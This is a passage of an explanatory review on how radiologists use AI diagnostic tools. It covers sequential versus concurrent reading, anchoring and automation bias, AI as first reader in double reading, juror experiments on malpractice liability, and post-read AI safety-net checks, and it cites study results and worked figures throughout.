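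Incentives were weaker in all these experiments than in a hospital because no patient's care depended on the answer. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but missing a disease still had less serious consequences than it would in practice. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that feeling accountable for their own decisions could make radiologists less prone to automation bias. However, the aneurysm readers' legal worries suggest that accountability can also lead radiologists to follow a prompt they don't believe. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a radiologist expects more blame for missing a disease that the AI had marked or for ordering a test that turned out to be unnecessary.

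## Reading first and seeing the AI second

In sequential reading, a hospital hides the AI output until the radiologist has recorded a provisional answer. The radiologist can then revise that answer before signing the report. This differs from post-read quality assurance, in which the AI checks a finished report.

### Why the order could matter

The order would make no difference to an ideal reasoner. In the odds calculations used above for concurrent support, the radiologist multiplies the odds from their own reading by the strength of the AI evidence, and the product is the same in either order. If radiologists' answers depend on when the AI output appears, the order must have changed how they search or weigh the evidence.

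One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A radiologist who sees a prompt before forming an opinion may start from "probably cancer" and look for signs that confirm it. Radiologists who record an answer first start from their own opinion instead. They also search the whole image before a prompt can narrow the search, which should help them find cancers the AI hasn't marked.

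Radiologists who read first can also become anchored to their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, review several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision. They have already invested effort in it, they look for evidence that supports it, and in one study they regretted reversals more even when the outcome improved. Reopening a finished assessment also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. This reluctance could lead radiologists to reject good advice from the AI as well as bad.

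Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people in a 2021 experiment relied less on wrong AI advice if they had answered first. A 2019 experiment found only a marginal gain in overall performance, and another found no anchoring.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Long before the current generation of AI, radiologists had computer-aided detection (CAD) software that marked suspicious places on mammograms. They were meant to read the mammogram unaided first, then look at the software's marks and reconsider any marked place they had passed over.

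In theory, this procedure can't cause an omission error, because the radiologist has already searched the whole breast and uses the prompts only to add findings. But in one study summarised by Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided. In another, by Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best.

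In the best-known outcome study, Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening with and without CAD on a population scale. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, which suggests that radiologists using CAD were worse at telling which women had cancer. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The intended procedure could break down in several ways. A radiologist in a hurry might look at the prompts early. One who is unsure about a faint density might dismiss it when no prompt appears. A radiologist might also search less carefully the first time, knowing that the prompts are coming. Modern software can prevent the first problem by hiding its output until the radiologist has recorded an answer, but it can't make the radiologist search carefully.

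Given the MASAI results, these older studies are a poor guide to screening with current software. But even with better software, radiologists are still tempted to rely on it during the first look.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues directly tested the effect of reading first. Their 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI output and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and added a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

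| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 s | 139 s |
| Images on which readers called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

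*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

Readers who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. If the small differences in accuracy are real, showing the output immediately, rather than after readers had answered, raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. Showing it immediately would therefore improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings and outperformed the readers.

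That calculation counts all errors equally, although some are worse than others. When the AI was right, readers who saw its output immediately reported fewer false findings (4% against 6%) but missed slightly more real ones (11% against 8%). Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so overall accuracy mostly reflects how well readers recognised that a finding was absent.

The red triangles provide more direct evidence of anchoring. A finding with a score of 61% isn't much more likely to be real than one with a score of 58%, but only the first gets a triangle. Readers who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of findings with scores just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Readers who answered before seeing the AI reported 25% and 40%. They hardly ever changed an answer after seeing it, so most of their 15-point jump must come from differences between the findings.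 The triangle probably accounts for roughly 13 points of the 28-point jump among readers who saw the AI from the start.

The readers who answered first made 10,560 judgements and revised 70 of them, or 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the revisions, they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one it hadn't flagged. They also spent little time looking at the AI output, which may be why the extra step didn't make them slower. But reading times varied from about one minute per image for the fastest participant to over six for the slowest, so a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

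Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of readers who saw the AI's output immediately reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who answered first. For less serious findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. This is reassuring if it means radiologists check more carefully when more is at stake, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

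The experiment has other limitations. It compared small groups of different people, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.1). They also chose X-rays on which radiologists tended to disagree, so the reference standard was sometimes doubtful.

### Prostate MRI in both orders

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer on MRI scans, with biopsy results as the reference standard. The radiologists first read 75 scans, judging each one before seeing the AI output. At least 30 days later, they read 100 scans with the AI output shown from the start. Fifty of the scans were the same in both parts.

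The sequential part recorded every change of mind. The table covers all 600 readings, eight for each of the 75 scans.

| First answer | Final answer | Readings | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | Kept | 416 | 304 |
| Agreed with the AI | Changed | 3 | 0 |
| Disagreed with the AI | Changed to the AI's answer | 37 | 29 |
| Disagreed with the AI | Kept | 144 | 64 |

Readers switched to the AI's answer 37 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. They switched away from it three times, each time replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The net gain of 18 correct answers raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.2%, compared with 69.3% for the AI alone.

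Radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 readings, and the AI was right in 109 of them. They switched to its answer in 27% of the cases where it was right and 11% of those where it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they rejected most of the good advice. Switching every time would have raised their accuracy to the AI's 69.3%, and switching only when the AI was right would have raised it to about 81%. Resolving disagreements couldn't have raised it much further, because the radiologists and the AI had made the same mistake in 112 readings.

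Reading first also didn't fully prevent omission errors. The AI missed four of the cancers, and eight radiologists read each one, for a total of 32 readings. Radiologists caught the cancer in 19 of these readings before seeing the AI's result, but reversed three of those 19 correct answers after seeing that the AI had found nothing. Four cancers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the reversals show that a radiologist can find a cancer unaided and then dismiss it because of the AI.

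The 50 scans that appeared in both parts allow a comparison of the two orders.

| | No AI | AI after a first answer | AI at once | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Sensitivity | 81.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 53.7% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| Median time per scan | 123 s | 145 s | 116 s | – |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. Sequential reading took about 29 seconds longer per scan than seeing the AI's answer from the start, which would add roughly 48 minutes over 100 scans. Across all scans, final answers matched the AI's in 75.5% of sequential readings and 78.4% of readings with the AI shown from the start.

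Practice and feedback could also explain these differences. Everyone read sequentially first, so practice could have made them faster in the second part. Before that part, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist how their own accuracy compared with the AI's, which could have made them more willing to follow it. A better test would randomise the order of the two parts and leave out the feedback.

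In both experiments, the order changed agreement with the AI by only two or three points and overall accuracy by about one. The AI was more accurate than the readers, so any reluctance to follow it would probably have lowered their accuracy. Sequential reading might work better with a less reliable tool, because when only about one alert in five is true, as at the VA, a radiologist who sticks to a careful first answer will usually be right.

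### When the AI gives the first opinion

If an AI replaces the first radiologist in double reading and the second radiologist sees its marks, the human reviews the AI's reading. This reverses the order of sequential reading, and we might expect the AI's opinion to anchor the radiologist's.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this arrangement on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first opinion came from a commercial AI or from one of five other radiologists. They also randomly chose whether to tell the second reader the source. Marks from the AI and the radiologists looked the same, and the second reader could accept them, reject them or add others.

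When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from the AI. Yet the final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. (The paper's abstract presents these as the accuracy of the first readers, but its results section makes clear that they describe the final decisions.)

Both results can be true because the AI made more mistakes. Its first opinions were right 74.0% of the time, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists. As an illustration, suppose second readers correct 40% of the AI's errors and 25% of a colleague's, so that the odds of correction are exactly twice as high for the AI's errors (2 to 3 against 1 to 3). Suppose they also wrongly change 5% of correct first opinions from either source.

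| Per 1,000 breasts | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion right | 740 | 845 |
| First opinion wrong | 260 | 155 |
| Errors that the second reader corrects | 104 | 39 |
| Correct opinions that the second reader spoils | 37 | 42 |
| **Final decision right** | **807** | **842** |

The second reader corrects far more errors after the AI, but 156 of its errors remain, against 116 of the radiologist's. To catch up, second readers would have to correct about 53% of the AI's errors. In general,

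final accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *a* is the accuracy of the first opinion, *s* the share of correct opinions that the second reader spoils and *c* the share of errors they correct. A high *c* is a good sign about the second reader's behaviour, but it doesn't make up for a low *a* unless the difference in *c* is large enough.

Much of the AI's disadvantage came from its threshold. The researchers set it to match the AI's sensitivity to the radiologists' average, and at that setting the AI's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false positives for the second reader to remove, but more missed cancers.

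As first readers, radiologists and the AI had nearly the same sensitivity (84.3% and 83.6%), but sensitivity in the final decisions was 90.7% when a radiologist read first and only 85.2% when the AI did. One reason is that second readers dismissed 13 cancers the AI had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had marked. They may have become so used to rejecting the AI's false positives that they rejected some true positives, though many of these cancers were also small or subtle.

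Second readers were more critical when they knew where an opinion came from, correcting first-reader errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when the researchers concealed the source. In the veterinary experiment, by contrast, seeing the AI first made readers agree with it more. Radiologists may scrutinize an opinion more when they have to review it than when it is meant to help them, and the second readers had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

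The researchers estimate that, at a screening prevalence of 0.6%, 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled under the AI-first arrangement and 168 under the radiologist-first arrangement. Both rates are several times the 48 per 1,000 recalled under standard reading in Córdoba. The second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and were reading a set with unusually many cancers, so the difference between the arrangements is more informative than the rates themselves.

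Programmes can stop one reader's opinion from anchoring the other's by keeping the two independent and sending disagreements to arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists in this way. The programme detected about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. Later evidence from the trial suggests that the radiologists who settled these disagreements gave the AI's flags less weight than a colleague's. With independent reading, radiologists therefore still have to decide how much to trust the AI, but they do so at arbitration.

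### How jurors judge an override

Reading first may have a legal advantage even if it does little for accuracy. A 2026 study in *Nature Health* by researchers from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall University tested this with a hypothetical malpractice case, which Penn State describes in *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The physician wants to give a clot-dissolving drug, which would be dangerous if the patient were bleeding. The AI correctly flags the head CT as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

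The 282 participants acted as jurors, and each saw one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference.

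In both versions, the radiologist made the same error and overrode the same correct alert. Participants may have seen the second read as greater care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also suggests that a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the scenario, because the radiologist overrode the AI.

The experiment didn't measure whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate. The researchers call that benefit theoretical, and the prostate and veterinary results give little reason to expect a large one. The experiment also didn't test a case in which the AI misses the bleed, where a recorded first answer could even hurt the radiologist's legal defense. In the prostate study, radiologists abandoned a correct first answer 11 times after seeing the AI's output, and a patient's lawyer could use a record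 of such a change to argue that the radiologist had the right answer and dropped it.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

An earlier experiment by the same research group, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, varied what the AI had found and what jurors knew about its errors. In that experiment, 652 participants judged a missed brain bleed and another 682 judged a missed lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

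| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

More participants sided with the patient when a radiologist missed something the AI had found than when the radiologist had worked without AI. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The penalty was about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed. In the 2026 experiment, the share who sided with the patient after a double read was close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI. Reading first therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty,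 although this compares two separate experiments.

Telling jurors that half of the AI's positive results were false (a PPV of 50%) had a similar effect for the brain bleed but a much smaller one for lung cancer. The VA's tool had a PPV of 21%, so a radiologist who was sued for overriding one of its alerts could tell the jury that about four in five of those alerts were false.

The error rate for negative results helped radiologists when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Jurors may have concluded that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a reliable tool missed it. That inference is weak, because even a poor tool has a low rate of wrong negatives when a disease is rare. Bernstein offers a different explanation for the effect of both error rates. He thinks people tend to see AI as infallible and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

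When the AI's error rate wasn't given, a miss by the AI didn't significantly help or harm the radiologist's defence. So a radiologist who relies on the absence of an alert can't count on the AI's mistake as a defence.

Participants in these experiments judged short written cases online, each on their own. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses on both sides and deliberate together, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury.

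### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

Experiments on treatment decisions have found a related pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, after which the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The physicians stood in for the independent medical experts whose opinions often decide cases in German courts.

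The scenario concerned the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave an average of 5.45 for accepting its advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians' averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly.

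Rejecting the AI was therefore most damaging when it also meant departing from standard care. Radiology is different because the AI interprets an image, and there may be no standard answer to compare its interpretation with. But if an alert turns out to be correct, it looks in hindsight like the answer any careful radiologist should have reached.

### How liability discourages overrides

Some of the aneurysm readers and some of the radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey worried about the legal risk of overriding the AI, and that worry can lead radiologists to report findings they doubt. The brain-bleed experiment gives a rough idea of how strong this incentive could be. When jurors weren't told the AI's error rates, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 56.3% if there was no AI.

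In the earlier recall example, the threshold was a probability of about 3.2%. If a prompt makes a miss 1.3 times as bad for the radiologist, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. The shift is small for a single patient, but it applies to every doubtful prompt.

Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of overrides. Juries mostly hear about overrides of true alerts, because correctly rejecting a false alert doesn't injure a patient. If one of the 4,464 alerts that the VA's radiologists overrode had marked a real bleed and led to a lawsuit, jurors would see a radiologist ignoring a correct warning but not the thousands of other alerts. Telling jurors the AI's error rate would give them some of that context.

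Fear of liability can therefore make radiologists override the AI less often, even when what they see on the image hasn't changed. Agreement with the AI would rise, and so would false-positive reports and follow-up tests. Reading first might ease the pressure to agree, but each practice has to weigh that protection against the extra reading time, as Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

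## Post-read quality assurance: AI that checks the finished report

Unlike sequential reading, post-read quality assurance alerts radiologists only when the AI's findings differ from their report. These systems usually issue an alert only when the AI has found something the radiologist didn't report, so they can catch missed findings but not findings the radiologist reported in error.

### How the check works and where it fails

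Suppose a radiologist has signed a head CT report that mentions no bleeding. AI analyses the images, unless it has already done so for triage. Language-processing software turns the report into a list of findings, and the system compares this list with the AI's. A filter removes disagreements that probably don't matter, and a reviewer looks at the rest. If the reviewer agrees with the AI, the radiologist adds a correction, called an addendum, to the report and tells the treating physician.

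| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| AI analyses the images | It misses the same bleed as the radiologist, so there is no disagreement |
| Software extracts the report's findings | It misreads vague or unusual wording |
| System compares the two lists | It counts a finding that the radiologist described but misjudged as agreement |
| Filter removes unimportant disagreements | It removes one that mattered |
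| Reviewer looks at the scan | The reviewer dismisses a true alert or accepts a false one |
| Radiologist amends the report | The correction comes too late to help the patient |

Misses shared by the radiologist and the AI are a particular problem when a hospital uses the same AI before and after the read. If a radiologist overlooks a bleed because the triage software didn't flag it, the same software will find no disagreement with the report afterwards.

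Vague reports can also lead the software to treat a finding as missed when the radiologist saw it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. In a sample of 529 reports that the system had flagged, 94 contained phrases such as "known extensive disease". A radiologist who writes this has seen that the lungs are abnormal, but the software can't match the phrase to a particular finding.

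The comparison also can't detect errors of judgement. If a radiologist reports a lung nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, the AI output and the report both include the nodule, so the comparison finds no discrepancy. But according to Topff and colleagues, 60–80% of radiological errors are failures to notice something, so this type of check addresses the most common kind of error.

### From 5,289 alerts to 35 missed findings

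The Dutch system flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist who worked for its maker, Oxipit, reviewed all of them and judged that 47 contained a missed finding that could affect the patient's care. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of these findings. They decided that seven of the others weren't clearly present, three were already known and unchanged, and two weren't clinically relevant. Oxipit's radiologist couldn't see the patients' earlier images, which would have helped identify the known findings.

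That makes 151 reviews for each confirmed miss. The cancer centre needed fewer (96) than the general hospital (188), probably because more of its patients had abnormalities. Radiologists had reported abnormalities on about half of its X-rays, compared with 30% at the general hospital.

The yield also varied by type of finding. Some X-rays had more than one flagged finding, so the counts in this table add up to more than 5,289.

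| Finding | Flagged | Confirmed misses | Flagged per confirmed miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 3,869 | 25 | 155 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 1,757 | 4 | 439 |
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) | 169 | 6 | 28 |
| Misplaced medical device | 25 | 0 | – |

Switching off the consolidation alerts would have removed about 30% of the flagged findings, but the hospitals would have failed to catch four of the 35 confirmed misses. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital should decide for each type of finding whether to have the AI check it.

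Despite the number of alerts, the external review took less than five hours in total, or about three seconds per X-ray and under nine minutes per confirmed miss. The review was quick, but the reviewer may have dismissed some real misses. More than 99% of the alerts did not lead to a confirmed miss, and both alert fatigue and the low-prevalence effect could make a reviewer under those conditions too quick to reject the next alert. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 X-rays that the reviewer dismissed, so the true number of misses could be higher than 35.

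Radiologists in general seem to miss more than this study found. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* cites estimates that they miss findings in 3–5% of their daily work, while Topff and colleagues confirmed misses on 0.14% of the Dutch X-rays. Much of the gap is probably because they counted only a few types of finding, and only if missing them could harm the patient.

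### Fewer alerts, and what the filter removes

A US health system instead filtered out almost all potential alerts. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a check on urgent CT scans that Aidoc's software had analysed for brain haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism and neck fractures. The check emailed the quality team only if the report was negative, the AI rated a positive finding as highly probable, and the radiologist had not opened the AI output.

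Between March 2020 and September 2022, the AI gave a positive result on 12,412 of 111,674 scans. Only 46 of those met all three conditions, and reviewers confirmed a missed diagnosis on 26 of them, or one for every 1.8 reviews. The quality team received an alert about once every three weeks, so false alerts were unlikely to cause alert fatigue.

This efficiency depends on checking only cases in which the radiologist did not open the AI output. If a radiologist opens the output and still reports nothing, the system treats the override as deliberate and does not flag it. But deliberate overrides can be wrong. In the prostate experiment, radiologists rejected most of the correct advice they saw. Cross-Check QA would not have flagged any of those errors, so the 26 misses include only those that radiologists made without looking at the AI's result. A hospital that wants to find automation neglect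 would also have to review at least a sample of the overrides made after the radiologist opened the output.

A system can also reduce alerts by looking for one well-defined problem. In a 2023 study by Cavallo and colleagues, cited by Topff and colleagues, software searched emergency CT scans for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and 34 of the reports received an addendum.

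*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, a research system for chest X-rays that avoids the problem of interpreting text. It compares boxes that radiologists draw around abnormalities with boxes from an AI detector. If an AI box overlaps none of the radiologist's, RADAR flags that region for a second look. This works only if radiologists mark every abnormality on the image as well as describing it, which would add work to an ordinary read.

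To test RADAR, the researchers simulated misses by deleting one box from about 30% of the abnormal X-rays. RADAR found 204 of the 263 deleted abnormalities, a recall (sensitivity) of 0.78. Its precision (PPV) was 0.44, or about 2.3 suggestions for each correct one. Adding a filter that first removed normal-looking X-rays raised precision to 0.48 but lowered recall to 0.69, or about 23 fewer abnormalities found.

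These figures are weak evidence of how RADAR would perform in a hospital. Real misses are often faint or hidden behind other structures, while a randomly deleted box can contain an obvious abnormality. Misses were also far more common in the test than in practice. The published results imply that RADAR made a false suggestion in roughly a third of the cases without a deleted box. If that rate held in a hospital with one relevant miss per 700 X-rays, as in the Dutch study, RADAR would make about 300 suggestions for each correct one.

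Vutukuri and colleagues argue that moderate precision could reduce over-reliance, because radiologists would have to judge each suggestion for themselves. But frequent false suggestions could also teach radiologists to dismiss them. The researchers haven't yet tested how radiologists respond.

### An alert before the report is submitted

PRAIM, a study in the German breast screening programme, tested an AI check that runs after the radiologist has judged an exam but before the report is final. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each exam independently, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist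 used it.

The software combined two functions that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had proposed in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). It tagged exams as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious, and it had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious exams normal, the software showed an alert with the region marked. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

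| What happened in the AI group | Exams |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for a safety-net alert | 3,959 |
| A radiologist judged the exam unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, while those in the prostate experiment switched to the AI's answer in only 20% of disagreements. The German alerts were probably more convincing because they appeared only on the most suspicious exams. Accepting an alert was also a smaller commitment, since a consensus conference still had to decide whether to recall the woman. Only about half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

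Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This probably overstates the benefit, because the second radiologist could have found some of them independently, and one suspicious reading is enough to send an exam to the consensus conference. But many may well have been missed without the AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 1.0 (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). The safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000. The study wasn't randomised, so the adjusted difference is uncertain.

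Finding a cancer also doesn't always help the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 20% of all cancers in the AI group. This early form may never spread, so treating it may do some women more harm than good.

The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, an override rate of 52%. The study doesn't show how many of the rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers in these women after two to three years of follow-up.

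### Reviews per confirmed miss

| System | Reviews | Confirmed misses | Reviews per confirmed miss | Exams checked per confirmed miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch chest X-ray system | 5,289 | 35 | 151 | 717 |
| PRAIM safety net | 2,233 | 204 | 10.9 | 1,278 |
| RADAR (simulated misses) | about 464 | 204 | 2.3 | – |
| Cross-Check QA | 46 | 26 | 1.8 | 4,295 |

Cross-Check QA needed the fewest reviews per confirmed miss, but it also found the fewest misses per scan checked. The number of reviews per confirmed miss leaves out misses that a system never flagged, so a hospital can improve it just by making the filter stricter.

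The studies also defined a confirmed miss differently. PRAIM required a cancer diagnosis, and the Dutch study relied on a second radiologist's opinion. In the RADAR study, a miss was a box that the researchers had deleted themselves.

The number of reviews also doesn't measure how long they take. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net exams and 30 seconds on exams about which the AI made no confident prediction. If the alerts caused the entire difference, 2,233 of them would have added about 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer. This estimate is rough because suspicious exams take longer to read anyway. Still, 13 minutes is more than the nine in the Dutch study, even though the Dutch reviewer looked at 14 times as many cases for each confirmed miss.

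The largest deployment doesn't allow this calculation. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) covers a July 2026 study in *Radiology* that evaluated breast screening with DeepHealth software. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same research, gives the total as 577,742 mammograms, 208,495 of them from the period with AI. Radiologists saw AI prompts and a suspicion category during the read, and the workflow also included a post-read check called Safeguard Review.

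*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this check worked in the same deployment. If the AI's score was above a threshold and the radiologist hadn't recalled the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the exam. A specialist who agreed with the AI discussed the exam with the first radiologist, who made the final decision. Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 exams (8.0%).

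Cancer detection rose from 4.59 per 1,000 exams before the AI to 5.58 with it, or about 207 more cancers than at the earlier rate. Louis and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of Safeguard Review from that of the prompts during the read. If the review accounted for the whole increase, it took about 81 reviews to find each additional cancer, and more if the prompts accounted for part of it. An editorial on the *Radiology* study questioned the review's efficiency, according to Hall. Louis and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomised groups, and all nine researchers were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth.

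### What a safety net does to the first read

Like sequential reading, a check after the report keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's first search. The Dutch radiologists were fully protected from this influence because Topff and colleagues ran the software only on old reports.

The protection was incomplete in PRAIM because the "normal" tags were visible on the worklist before the radiologist judged the exam, though the safety net stayed hidden until afterward. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that these tags may prevent unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The same bias could lead radiologists to miss cancers that the AI wrongly tagged as normal.

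The results are weak evidence of this. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 normal-tagged exams in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and in 25 of 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). But these counts are small, and radiologists chose which exams to read with the software, so the two groups may have differed. Recalls of women with normal-tagged exams were also slightly more common in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that radiologists were reading these exams less carefully.

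But as with the older CAD software, radiologists who know a check is coming may search less carefully. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the check catches half of the cases the radiologist misses.

| | Careful first read | Less careful first read |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the radiologist | 80 | 60 |
| Recovered by the check | 10 | 20 |
| **Found in total** | **90** | **80** |

The less careful radiologist finds no more disease with the check than the careful one would have found without it. Yet the check recovers twice as many misses, so it appears more useful. In general, if the radiologist would find a share *r* of disease without a check, and the check recovers a share *m* of misses, the benefit disappears once the radiologist's own sensitivity has fallen by

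(1 − *r*) × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

With *r* at 80%, this is 20 percentage points if the check recovers half of the misses and five if it recovers a fifth. So if the check recovers few misses, even a small increase in misses among radiologists who rely on it would cancel its benefit. The formula assumes that the check catches these additional misses at the same rate as the others, which may not be true.

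None of these studies measured whether radiologists read less carefully when they expected a check. The counts from Cross-Check QA and PRAIM can't show whether they did, because less careful first reads would leave more misses to catch. Relying on the check could have reduced its benefit in PRAIM, but the higher overall detection rate makes it unlikely that the benefit was cancelled out. Eisemann and colleagues note that their radiologists were still learning to use the software, so their behaviour could change.

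The DeepHealth study comes closest to addressing this issue. According to Hall, the researchers acknowledged that knowing about Safeguard Review may have influenced how often radiologists recalled women. A radiologist might leave a doubtful exam for the specialist to catch, or might recall the woman immediately so that a specialist wouldn't question the decision. General radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, which fits the second possibility better, but the AI prompts during the read could also explain the increase.

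Researchers could test for reliance directly by randomly telling radiologists either that an AI will check their answers or that nothing will, then comparing their first answers on the same scans before any alert appears. The scans should include disease that the AI misses, because reliance is most harmful in those cases. In PRAIM, the safety net could alert on only 1.5% of exams, so a radiologist who relied on it would usually have had no alert to prompt a second look.

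### Checking before signature or afterwards

PRAIM's safety net could correct an error before the woman received her result. With Cross-Check QA, the hospital documented the addendum and told the treating team within 24 hours of the original signature in 85% of cases. That is fast for an audit but may be too late for a patient with a brain haemorrhage, especially if a doctor has already given a drug that makes bleeding worse. A missed lung nodule is less urgent, but a review months later could still delay a cancer diagnosis.

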